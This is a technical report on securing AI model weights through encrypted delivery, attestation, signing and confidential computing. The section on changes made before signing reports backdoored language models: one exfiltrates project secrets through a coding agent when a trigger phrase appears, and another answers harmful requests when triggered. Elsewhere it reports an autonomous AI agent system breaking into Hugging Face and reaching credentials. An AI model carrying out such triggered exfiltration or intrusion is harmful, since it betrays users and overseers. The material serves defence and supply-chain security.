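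A stolen login token is far more valuable to a thief. He can make his own key pair, send the public key with the token, and receive a link to the model and a data key that he can open. HPKE has still worked correctly, because only the holder of the private key can read the response, and the thief holds that key. For a consumer app, he may not need to steal a token, since he can open his own account. Limiting how many models an account may request helps when every user has a different model, but not in the example, where all the company's users share one model.

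An attacker who intercepts the TLS connection doesn't need a token either. The attacker replaces the app's public key with their own, decrypts the data key in the response, and re-encrypts it to the app's original public key so that the app works normally. Pinning prevents this on an honest user's phone.

The phone's owner can modify the app to submit a public key he chose, or leave the request unchanged and save the data key when the app decrypts it. Either way, the backend receives a valid token and a well-formed public key. Hiding a password inside the genuine app wouldn't help, because he can extract it and put it in the modified one.

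### Checking that the request comes from the genuine app

App Attest on iPhones and Play Integrity on Android let the backend check the app and the device. With App Attest, the phone creates a key pair in its security chip, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on genuine Apple hardware. The app can then sign its requests with that key. With Play Integrity, Google issues a verdict on whether the app is the version that Google Play distributes and whether the device passes Google's integrity checks. The app passes this verdict to the backend. Cossack Labs advises running these checks before the phone downloads the model.

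The evidence has to cover the public key in the request. Otherwise, an attacker could get valid evidence from the genuine app on one phone and attach it to a request that contains the attacker's own key. The backend can prevent this by sending a fresh random number and requiring the app to include that number and a digest of its public key in the data that Apple's key signs or Google's verdict covers. A modified app then fails the check, and the genuine app requests evidence only for keys it generated itself.

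That reasoning fails when the attacker controls the operating system. He can install the genuine app from the store and alter it in memory, either replacing the public key just before the app requests the evidence or reading the data key after it has been delivered correctly. Play Integrity is meant to detect phones whose owners have taken full control of Android, but some owners can hide it. App Attest mainly verifies the app and the hardware, and can't be relied on to identify every iPhone with a compromised operating system. Strict rules also exclude honest customers. For example, vixentael recommends blocking copies of the app that didn't come from an official store, which shuts out users of Android phones sold without Google's services.

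For these reasons, the Cossack Labs design treats attestation as one signal in an anti-fraud system. A failed attestation, an invalid app signature or the same public key on two devices is enough to block a user. Weaker signs, such as frequent reinstallation or too many requests, raise a risk score that leads to extra login checks or delays. At high scores, the design calls for the backend to restrict the account and the app to delete its models. A modified app can ignore the order to delete, but the user can't stop the backend from restricting the account.

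### Where plaintext appears on the phone

Even if the request is genuine and the delivery goes as planned, readable secrets appear on the phone at several points:

- The data key is in the app's memory from the moment the app unwraps it until the app erases it.
- The weights are in memory between decryption and re-encryption. If the company encrypted the model in chunks, the app can convert one chunk at a time and never hold the whole model in readable form during this step.
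- The weights may be in a file when the model loads. vixentael notes that Core ML, Apple's software for running models, required a plaintext file at that point.
- The weights stay readable in memory for as long as the model runs.

The talk suggests a way to avoid the plaintext file in Core ML. The developer defines a custom layer whose weights stay encrypted until the main processor decrypts them, just before they go to the graphics processor. Ordinary ciphers don't run well on the graphics processor because its small programs have little fast memory, so vixentael proposes disguising the weights there instead of encrypting them. This shortens the exposure, but an attacker who controls the phone can still extract the model after delivery.

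### One ciphertext for everyone, or one for each user

In Cossack Labs' original project, where every user had an individual model, vixentael could accept the loss of a single one as harmless and concentrate on preventing the loss of many. The company in the example can still encrypt its one model separately for each user, or it can encrypt it once and wrap the same data key for each phone. With a million users, the two designs compare as follows:

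| | A separate ciphertext and data key for each user | One ciphertext, with its data key wrapped for each phone |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2.3 million GB if the company keeps every copy | 2.3 GB, plus 80 bytes for each response |
| Caching | A CDN can't reuse one user's file for another | A CDN can serve the same file to everyone |
| A data key leaks | Opens one user's file | Opens every copy of the file |
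| Readable weights leak from one phone | The model is lost | The model is lost |

Producing a separate ciphertext for each user would take little computing power. At the 13.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid gave for AES on one processor core, encrypting a million copies would take about 46 hours. The company could also encrypt each copy on request and delete it after an hour, as in the original project, which would reduce the storage to a small fraction of the figure in the table. It would still have to send all 2.3 million GB from its own servers, because no two users would download the same bytes.

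Encrypting the model separately for each user limits the damage from a leaked data key, but not from leaked weights. If all users share one encrypted file, someone can post its 64-character key on a forum, and anyone who can still download the file can open it. If each user has a different key, a thief has to publish the model itself. That is more work, but he only has to do it once, so the company in the example is better off avoiding the extra expense and using the shared file. Separate encryption makes sense when the models differ, especially if each works only with its own user's data and is of little use to anyone else.

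### Recorded traffic and quantum computers

Everything so far assumes that an attacker can't work out a private key from a public one. A large enough quantum computer could do this for the elliptic curves that HPKE and most TLS connections have relied on. An attacker can therefore record a delivery today and decrypt it once such a machine exists, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Destroying the phone's temporary private key wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could recalculate it from the public key in the recording, then unwrap the data key and decrypt the model.

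Barnes and Connolly (2025), in *Post-Quantum and Post-Quantum/Traditional Hybrid Algorithms for HPKE*, call it conventional wisdom that a machine of this kind will probably exist within the lifetime of information encrypted today. The danger seems modest for the phone model in the example, because newer models will probably have surpassed it by then and thieves can already try to extract it from a phone. The danger is greater for a model trained on private records, which may stay sensitive for decades.

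The symmetric part of the scheme can stay as it is, because quantum computers don't threaten AES-256 in the same way. The key exchange needs a quantum-resistant replacement, and the leading candidate is ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024. ML-KEM is relatively new, so many designs combine it with an elliptic-curve key exchange. An attacker then has to break both, so a flaw in ML-KEM would leave the connection as safe against ordinary computers as it is now.

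This combination became a proposed internet standard for TLS in August 2026. In *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues (2026) define three versions and describe one of them, X25519MLKEM768, as widely deployed. The official registry marks that version as recommended. To set up the keys with it, the phone sends 1,216 bytes and the server sends 1,120, compared with 32 bytes each for the curve X25519 alone. The extra bytes are trivial next to a 2.3 GB download. Java's developers added all three versions to the language's main toolkit in January 2026 (Chao, 2026, *Implement JEP 527*).

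Upgrading TLS protects the delivery from someone who records it on the network, but TLS ends at the load balancer, where someone could still record both the public key and the wrapped data key. Protecting against that requires using the new algorithms in HPKE too. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that the security of the TLS method depends on how TLS 1.3 ties the keys to the whole exchange of messages, so developers can't simply copy it into HPKE.

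HPKE is further behind. RFC 9180 has only informational status, and its intended replacement, a July 2026 draft by Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues (2026), was still waiting for approval in September. The post-quantum algorithms are in a separate document, which was also unfinished when Barnes and Connolly (2026) revised it that July. With the combination of ML-KEM-768 and X25519 from the 2025 draft, the wrapped data key would grow from 80 bytes to 1,168. Go's standard library already supports this combination and uses it in the example in *package hpke*. Mullan's *Post-Quantum algorithms for Hybrid Public Key Encryption*, a request to add such algorithms to Java, was still open in January 2026.

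## How does a recipient know that a model file has not been altered?

If a phone decrypts its download without an error, the file came from someone who had the data key. In the example, that could be any customer, because the company sends the same key to every phone. A digital signature lets the phone check that the file came from the company, because anyone can verify the signature but only the company can create it.

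### Why checksums and authentication tags fall short

Many download pages print a file's digest, often called a checksum, beside the link. By comparing it with the digest of the received file, a user can detect a broken download or a failing disk, but not tampering by an attacker who controls the page, since the attacker can replace both the file and the printed digest. The digest is useful against such an attacker only if it reaches the user by another route, such as a letter from the company to a hospital. The company would have to use that route again for every release, whereas with signatures it has to deliver a public key only once.

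Authentication tags don't help either, because an attacker who extracts the data key from his own phone can compute valid tags for altered weights. If he can also write to the bucket or to the content-delivery network (CDN), every phone that downloads the model will accept his version. A separate data key for each user would limit him to forging his own copy, but an insider who can unwrap all the keys could still forge any user's copy.

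### The OpenSSF Model Signing specification

A separate signature on each of a model's files would let an attacker combine genuine files from different releases. The usual remedy is one signature over a list of all the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for this on 25 June 2025, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works for any type of model:

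1. The signing program computes a digest, for example with SHA-256, of every file, including the tokenizer and configuration as well as the weights.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a bundle, a small file that stays separate from the model.

The bundle is separate, so the signer doesn't have to change the model or its format. *Model Signing*, the documentation for the project's tool, describes the bundle as a JSON file that also holds the material needed to check the signature, such as a certificate.

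CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition for secure AI, recommends OMS and explains how to divide the hashing. One digest is enough for a small model. Larger models need one per file, so that several processor cores can work at once, and extremely large ones may need digests for portions of a file. Separate digests also let users check only the files they need when a download site offers the same weights in several formats. Mihai Maruseac of Google helped write both documents, so CoSAI's recommendation isn't an independent endorsement.

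### Whose key signs the manifest

OMS lets the signer choose how to prove his identity:

| Method | What the recipient needs beforehand | What an attacker would have to steal or deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair | The maker's public key | The private key |
| Certificate | The certificate of an authority he trusts | The private key, or the authority |
| Sigstore | The expected identity and Sigstore's own public keys | The signer's login, or Sigstore's certificate authority |

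A company that uses a key pair or an ordinary certificate has to guard the private key for years. It can keep that key in a hardware security module (HSM), as it does the wrapping key. The OMS tool supports HSMs.

Sigstore, a set of open-source signing services, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job can sign a model this way. The job proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, and Sigstore issues a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model. The job signs the manifest with a temporary private key and records the signature and certificate in a public log. It can then discard the key, which has no further use.

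A recipient can still verify a signature months after the signer's certificate has expired, because a log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The signer stores proof of that entry with the model, and the recipient checks it along with the signature.

The log makes it visible when a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, although Sigstore presents it as a way to stop such releases. An insider who can use the company's signing identity can still produce a valid signature, and phones will accept it until someone at the company notices the entry and acts. The public log also reveals who signed a model and when, but not its weights. A company that wants to keep a release quiet can run a private Sigstore instance instead.

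With the other methods, the recipient still has to obtain the right public key or certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from a web address belonging to the catalogue that supplies the models. Someone who took over the whole catalogue could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change, but one who downloaded it again for every check would not. The company in the example can put its public key inside the phone app, so that the key arrives through the app store and not from the server that delivers the model.

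### One changed weight

Suppose a weight in the phone model has the value 0.5. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte number format, its bits are 0011 1111 0000 0000. If an attacker flips the first bit, the weight becomes −0.5, but the file is still 2.3 GB and loads normally.

Altering the file changes, on average, about half of the 256 bits in its SHA-256 digest. Suppose the digest began with 9c41 before the change and begins with 07fa afterwards. The manifest still lists the original digest, so the comparison fails and the recipient rejects the model.

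The attacker can edit the manifest to list 07fa. The file then matches the manifest, but the signature no longer does, because the company computed it over the old list. Without the company's private key, the attacker can't make a new signature that verifies with the company's public key.

The attacker can sign the new manifest with his own key, and the signature will be mathematically valid. A program that accepts any valid signature would accept it. With the OMS tool, however, the user names the expected identity when checking a Sigstore signature, and a signature from anyone else fails. The attacker can also delete the bundle, which works if the recipient's software accepts unsigned models.

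The recipient also needs to check for extra files. The attacker could leave every listed file intact and add a Python file that the loading software runs, or a second set of weights that it loads instead of the listed one. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen et al., 2026) provides a verifier that rejects missing and additional files as well as modified ones.

### How long signing and checking take

Neither Maruseac and colleagues nor CoSAI publish timings, but hashing takes nearly all of the time and is easy to estimate. One core of a recent server processor with special instructions for SHA-256 can hash roughly 2 GB per second. At that speed, hashing takes just over a second for the 2.3 GB phone model and 70 seconds for the 140 GB hosted model. Checking takes about as long as signing, since both require the digest of every file. The signature covers only the short manifest, so computing it takes a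 tiny fraction of a second, although Sigstore adds several network requests.

SHA-256 processes a file in order, so a second core can't speed up the hashing of a single file. If the company splits the large model into eight equal files, eight cores could hash them in about 9 seconds, but a solid-state disk that reads 7 GB per second would take 20 seconds to read them. The server can also hash each file as it arrives, so that most of the hashing happens during the download.

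### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 2 of the company's model has a dangerous fault and version 3 fixes it. An attacker who controls the CDN can give new customers version 2 with its genuine manifest and signature, and every check in the example above will still pass.

A signed version number prevents this rollback on phones that have already accepted version 3. The app records the highest version it has accepted and refuses anything lower. The signed manifest in Fogel and colleagues' verifier ties the digests to an approved revision of the model. OMS launched without a standard field for the model version, though Maruseac and colleagues hoped to add one. The company can instead put the number in a small text file next to the weights, because the manifest covers that file too. A newly installed app has no record of earlier versions, so it should come with a minimum version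 number.

Version numbers don't stop an attacker who can block updates from keeping a phone on version 2 indefinitely after version 3 is released. Expiry dates limit how long this can last. Each day, the company can sign a short statement that names the current version and is valid for a week, and the app can refuse to run a model without an unexpired statement. A customer who is offline for two weeks then can't use the model unless the app makes an exception. A longer validity period is more convenient for the customer but gives an attacker more time to keep the phone on an old version. The app also needs a reliable clock, because it will accept an expired statement if someone sets the phone's date back.

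Revocation lets the company withdraw a model before its statement expires. The company publishes a signed list of the digests that apps must no longer accept. The attacker may block this list too, so it also needs an expiry date.

When a company revokes a leaked signing key, recipients who have only a public key must reject every signature made with it, and the company has to sign its models again. A thief can put a false date on a forged manifest, so these recipients can't tell old genuine signatures from new forgeries. Sigstore's log gives each signature an independent date, which makes it possible to keep the genuine ones. The Update Framework, an open specification that Sigstore uses to distribute its own public keys, combines version numbers, expiry dates and replaceable keys.

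### Who should check, and when

CoSAI assigns the main duty of checking the signature to the party that uses the model. That party should check it right after the download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory. OpenSSF also recommends checks when someone uploads a model to a hub (a site for sharing models), when a team selects it for an application, and when someone uses it to make another model. Each check detects only changes made between the signing and that check, so a file that passes at download can still change on the disk afterwards.

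In the example, the training job signs the finished model before anyone uploads it. Whenever a server behind the API starts, it decrypts the weights and then checks the signature. It should load the same bytes it hashed, because if it reads the files from the disk again, an attacker with write access can replace them in between. The check can't detect later changes to the weights in memory.

The phone checks the signature after the download and again when the app installs the model in its final location. The delivery scheme described earlier then encrypts the model again under a key that stays on the phone. Each time the app loads the model, it can use the authentication tag to detect changes, as long as the attacker doesn't have the phone's key. This needs no separate hashing step because the app already has to decrypt the whole file. This check protects the phone's owner from other people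 but does little to protect the company from the owner.

Legitimate changes also invalidate a model's signature. For example, when an engineer compresses the model from 16 to 4 bits per weight, the digests of its files change. CoSAI wants whoever makes the new version to check the original and then sign the result, so that later users can follow the chain of signatures back to the original. Without that chain, a recipient of the compressed model has to trust the engineer's claim that it came from the original.

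### Adoption by model hubs

Google proposed signing models with Sigstore in October 2023, but regular use began later. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and describes NGC as the first major hub to offer this. Version 1.0 of the OMS tool followed in early April, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the project.

NVIDIA's signature identifies the publisher, who may not have trained the model. One example in NVIDIA's announcement is a 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA released those files, but the user has to trust NVIDIA that they weren't altered between Meta and the catalogue.

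Google has tried a different arrangement on Kaggle, its site for data scientists. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, so the author doesn't have to learn a new tool. However, Kaggle itself confirms who the uploader is, so an attacker who took over that part of the site could obtain signatures in other people's names. CoSAI's September 2025 claim that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious distributor can be true only if the distributor doesn't control the signer's identity and users check the signature themselves.

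Microsoft and NVIDIA gave businesses similar advice in a joint paper in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they advised businesses to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. A business that follows this advice will record many such risks if it uses models from sites where signing is optional.

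Hugging Face, the best-known hub for open models, wasn't among the OMS adopters that OpenSSF named in 2025. The site has long let uploaders sign repository changes with a personal key, but doesn't require it. In September 2026, Fogel and colleagues wrote that its security measures focus more on malware and unsafe file formats than on hidden behaviour in the weights.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

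An intrusion in July 2026 showed why users might want a check that doesn't depend on the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI later revealed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (its hosted applications). It described its own container images and published packages more firmly, as "verified clean" (quoted in Alger, 2026, Security Magazine), but did not use that phrase for the models. Finding no evidence of tampering gives less assurance than comparing every hosted file with the one its author uploaded.

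Hugging Face later found no unauthorised commit (a recorded change to a repository) and no unauthorised package shipped through its software supply chain, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post by Dubach. Dubach warns that such findings don't prove the intruder lacked write access. None of this suggests that the agents altered a model. But users have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation unless their model was signed with a key outside the site's control, which would have let them check their copies themselves.

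### Changes made before signing

A valid signature shows that the files match what the signer signed. It does not show whether the signer was honest or whether someone altered the model before it was signed. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack of 2020 as an example of a leaked signing key, but the case is better known because attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key.

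*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery on 6 October 2026, shows how cheaply someone can produce a model with this problem. The company's researchers altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for letting a model write code and run commands. In all 50 tests where the user's request contained a chosen phrase, the model issued a command that sent the project's passwords and keys to the researchers. It took the correct action in all 50 tests without the phrase. Training took about two and a half hours on a rented graphics processor and cost about $8.

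With only 50 tests of each kind, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Even so, a user who didn't know the phrase would have had little chance of noticing anything. The altered model contains only the address of the malicious program, so whoever controls that address can change what the attack does without changing the model or any of its digests.

Alibaba's signature would expose the altered weights to a user who expected the original model, but it can't help someone who deliberately downloads a modified one. For example, users choose the "abliterated" models in ProjectDiscovery's title because their makers have edited the weights so that the models no longer refuse requests. A signature can at most identify who made the edit, and the user then has to decide whether to trust that person.

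*BadEngram* tested a much larger model and a subtler change. Some recent language models have a gated memory, which consists of a large table of learned values that the model looks up as it processes text, and a much smaller set of weights that control how those values enter the calculation. Fogel and colleagues altered only these weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, changing 32.8 million of about 176 billion parameters, or 0.019%.

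The researchers trained one altered version for each of two standard collections of harmful requests, and tested it on requests that they had kept out of training:

| | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The figures give the share of requests that produced a genuinely harmful answer. Without the trigger, the altered model gave one such answer on HarmBench and the original gave two, so an ordinary safety test would have raised no concern. The AdvBench version answered 84 of 100 harmless factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. The backdoor was less reliable than ProjectDiscovery's, but the task was different.

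In a separate experiment, Fogel and colleagues built a model with 14.2 million parameters to study how the backdoor worked. The trigger worked in 96.6% of cases, and the backdoor activated without it in only 0.1%. The model only sorted short sequences into five classes, so the results are more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting the danger to a real chatbot.

The researchers also tested whether signing would reveal the change to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Their verifier accepted the original files and rejected the altered ones, identifying exactly the six blocks of weights they had modified. A manifest covering only the memory table would have missed the change, because the table was intact. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier would also have accepted the altered model if its maker had signed it in that state.

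Signing earlier can narrow this gap. CoSAI recommends a signature at the end of training and another at publication, so that comparing the two would reveal changes an insider made in between. To address changes during training, a maker can also sign a record of the data and programs it used. Google's 2023 proposal combined Sigstore with SLSA, a specification for such records. A false record can still have a valid signature, but the signature identifies who made the claim. Researchers at F5 Labs note in the Help Net Security report that makers of open models often don't disclose their training data at all.

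A recipient may be able to detect some changes made before signing by examining the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for hidden triggers in language models. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and on unusual patterns inside the model when the trigger is present. Such a scan can give a recipient reason to reject a correctly signed model, but a clean result doesn't rule out backdoors the scanner wasn't designed to find.

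## Can weights be unlocked only on an approved server?

A signature lets a customer check where a model came from, but it doesn't stop the customer from copying the model. Suppose a hospital wants to run the company's 70-billion-weight model in its own data centre, so that patient records never leave the building. The company wants the hospital to use the model without being able to read the weights. If the company sends the data key to the hospital's account, as a cloud key service would, the hospital's administrators can decrypt the 140 GB file and keep a copy. The company therefore has to give the key to one approved program on suitable hardware, and keep it from the people who own that hardware.

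### Attested key release

The hospital's server needs a processor that can run a confidential virtual machine (VM), a TEE that encloses a whole operating system and its programs. It also needs a graphics processor (GPU) with a matching confidential mode. The company supplies the encrypted model and a serving program, and it runs a key broker. The exchange then works like this:

1. The hospital starts the confidential VM, and the processor computes digests of the software it loads.
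2. The serving program asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker accepts only once.
3. The program generates a temporary key pair, the transport key. The private half stays inside the VM.
4. The processor signs a report that ties together the digests, the challenge and the public half of the transport key. The GPU signs a second report about its own firmware and settings, tied to the same challenge.
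5. The broker checks both signatures and the manufacturers' certificates behind them, looks for revoked certificates, and compares the digests with the company's approved list.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key to the transport key and sends it.
7. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPU.

The challenge stops an administrator from changing the program and then resending a report recorded during a genuine start. The transport key stops the administrator from sending a genuine report with another public key, because the processor's signature covers the original key. If the administrator alters the serving program to write the decrypted weights to disk, the program's digest changes and the broker refuses to unlock them.

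Data centres already have software that hands out secrets, but it relies on trusting the administrators. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, a program uses an account to identify itself to a secrets broker. According to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, this requires trusting Kubernetes' own control software, which the hospital runs in the example. Attestation relies on evidence from the chip instead of the administrator's assurance. The server has to repeat the exchange after every restart because the key that protects a confidential VM's memory is temporary.

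Every update to the serving program changes its digest, so the company has to add the new version to the approved list before the hospital installs it, or the model won't start. The company also has to remove old versions with known flaws from the list. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing, stresses that attestation is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it.

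If the company runs the broker, the server needs a network connection to it at each start. A hospital that allows no outside connections needs a broker on site. That broker should run in a TEE as well, since the administrators could otherwise edit its list.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published an open standard for this kind of exchange in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) sets the conditions for a broker to release a model's key. Its purpose differs from that of the manifest in a model signature. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security that existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, whereas WCM "protects the model from the customer".

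WCM also lets the model's owner withdraw access later. A broker can easily refuse the next request, but it can't take back a key from a server already running. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique writes that the release decision has to survive software updates and expired authorisations. For a withdrawal to take effect before the next restart, the serving program has to renew its permission regularly and erase the weights when that permission expires. The hospital can cut the network connection, but it can't make the approved program ignore the missing reply without changing the program's digest.

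The standard comes with a public suite of 91 tests in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They check whether the protocol's logic gives the right decision, for example that a mismatch produces no key. The tests use synthetic certificates in place of the ones that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA issue, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key. A developer whose software passes all 91 tests knows that it follows the protocol, but still has to test the machine he plans to use. The missing GPU verification matters most for the hospital, because the weights spend nearly all their time on the GPU.

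OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. It also reports that two independent builds of its software development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. With repeatable builds, the company can compile the source code itself and confirm that the resulting digest matches the one on the approved list. However, the results are OPAQUE's own, and WCM is still a developer preview.

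Google has used similar hardware to run a closed model in customers' data centres. In April 2025, Google and NVIDIA announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud for customers' premises, using NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. This shows that a large developer considers the approach good enough for a valuable model, but it isn't independent evidence that a determined customer couldn't extract the weights.

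### What the processor and the GPU encrypt

Once the broker has released the key, the weights pass through several parts of the server. The hospital's administrators control the hypervisor, the software that starts and manages virtual machines, and on an ordinary server they could use it to read everything in a VM's memory. Intel TDX prevents this by encrypting the confidential VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. AMD SEV-SNP does much the same. Neither protects files the program writes to disk. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that TDX users have to set up disk encryption themselves.

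The weights next cross the PCIe connection to the GPU. Because the GPU can't read the confidential VM's memory directly, the driver inside the VM encrypts the weights with AES-GCM and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks its tag and decrypts it. Anyone who reads the buffer or records the PCIe traffic gets only ciphertext. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), each side also keeps its own count of messages and derives the nonce from it, so a message that an attacker records and resends fails the check. Blackwell GPUs don't need the bounce buffer if the processor supports a newer standard that encrypts the PCIe link in hardware.

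NVIDIA states that the driver also encrypts and signs the commands it sends to the GPU and the small programs (kernels) that the GPU runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, found that the contents of the commands are encrypted but some of the data describing their queue are not. An attacker could use that data to find the queue in memory and follow its activity, which gives clues about what the GPU is doing but doesn't reveal the weights. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and noted that the design is hard for outsiders to analyse because parts of it are proprietary.

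Confidential mode also restricts several other ways to get at the GPU's data. Most servers have a small management computer that lets technicians control the machine remotely, but in confidential mode it can read little more than the GPU's health. The GPU also turns off its hardware debugging port and performance counters. A development mode leaves the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a hospital technician can't use that mode to study the company's model.

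When a model runs on several GPUs, data also travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. The older H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, doesn't encrypt this traffic. The 140 GB model is too big for an 80 GB H100, and NVIDIA supports confidential use of several H100s only when all eight in a server belong to one VM. NVLink carries mostly intermediate results, not weights, so a probe on it threatens the patients' data more directly than the model.

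Blackwell encrypts NVLink, but software support lagged behind the hardware. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) still limited each confidential VM to one Blackwell GPU. The company's model fits on one B200, which has about 183 GB of usable memory. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain.

| Where the weights or results are | H100 | B200 |
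|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
| PCIe connection | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Commands to the GPU | Contents encrypted | Contents encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext, with access blocked | Sources disagree |

### Is the memory of a Blackwell GPU encrypted?

Published accounts disagree about whether the B200 encrypts its memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, added the memory encryption that the H100 lacked, but they had no access to a B100 in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues write that both the H100's generation and Blackwell leave GPU memory in plaintext. Asad and Grunseid, who tested B200s, say in their introduction that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their later list of encrypted boundaries includes only PCIe, commands and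 NVLink.

NVIDIA's documents don't fully settle whether the B200's memory traffic is encrypted. According to the August 2025 release notes, traffic between the RTX PRO 6000, a different Blackwell GPU, and its external memory is encrypted. The B200 entry in the same document has no such statement. The difference makes sense because the RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips on the circuit board, where someone could probe the connections, whereas the B200's memory is inside the same package as the processor. However, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention in passing "keys used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", without specifying which GPUs or which memories.

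The performance measurements are slightly more consistent with the B200 keeping its memory in plaintext. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow Blackwell noticeably, but Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of under 1% on a single well-configured B200. This is weak evidence, since dedicated hardware could encrypt the memory at full speed. The company would be wise to assume that the B200 holds the weights in plaintext, protected only by the GPU's block on access, until NVIDIA says otherwise.

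### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for an attacker who can copy raw GPU memory. Such a copy is easy to interpret when the memory has a regular layout, so CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters the 2 MB pages that make up each one. It can move the pages again while the model runs, for example after every 1,000 steps. It also sends meaningless traffic over PCIe to slow down anyone copying the memory that way. The GPU's address tables still direct the serving program to the right pages, so the model works as before.

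In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, 91% of the addresses normally pointed to neighbouring pages, and CloakLM reduced this to about 2%. The researchers then tried to rebuild models from copies of the memory by putting pieces in different orders until the output was right. They recovered up to 11 GB of weights in about eight hours without CloakLM, but failed to rebuild models as small as 64 MB in the same time when it was used. Scattering the pages took 1.6 to 3 seconds, and they measured no slowdown in the model's answers.

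That result assumes a fairly simple attacker, who tries out arrangements of the pages without looking for clues in the weight values. If the company had adapted an open model, a thief could compare each page with the open version to find where it belongs. Someone who copies the whole memory may also capture the address tables, which would let them undo the scrambling. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read these tables, and they describe their aim as making the attack more work, not keeping the weights secret.

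CloakLM also depends on a trustworthy host operating system and hypervisor, which in the example belong to the hospital, so it is unsuitable for this customer on its own. Inside a confidential VM, it could add some protection against a physical attack on the GPU, but Jain and colleagues ran their tests on L40S GPUs without confidential mode and simulated the PCIe recording in software.

A small model can run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors, where TDX encrypts the main memory and reduced the 7-billion-weight version's throughput by roughly 5 to 10%. With few simultaneous requests, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a processor, but the processor's cost advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. Running without a GPU isn't an option for the hospital's model, since the 70-billion-weight version didn't fit in the memory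 attached to one processor, and when spread over two it was too slow for the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token.

### What confidential mode costs

Published figures for the performance overhead of confidential mode range from under 1% to about 40%, mainly because the overhead depends more on the software and the workload than on the encryption itself. In the most detailed study, Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same B200 server with the same disks, once with confidential mode and TDX on and once with both off.

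| Study | Hardware | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Serving, with software fixes | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | Serving a model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Serving the same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s | Serving, stock software settings | 30 to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training | 10 to 13% |
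| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Serving Llama 2 7B | 4 to 8% |

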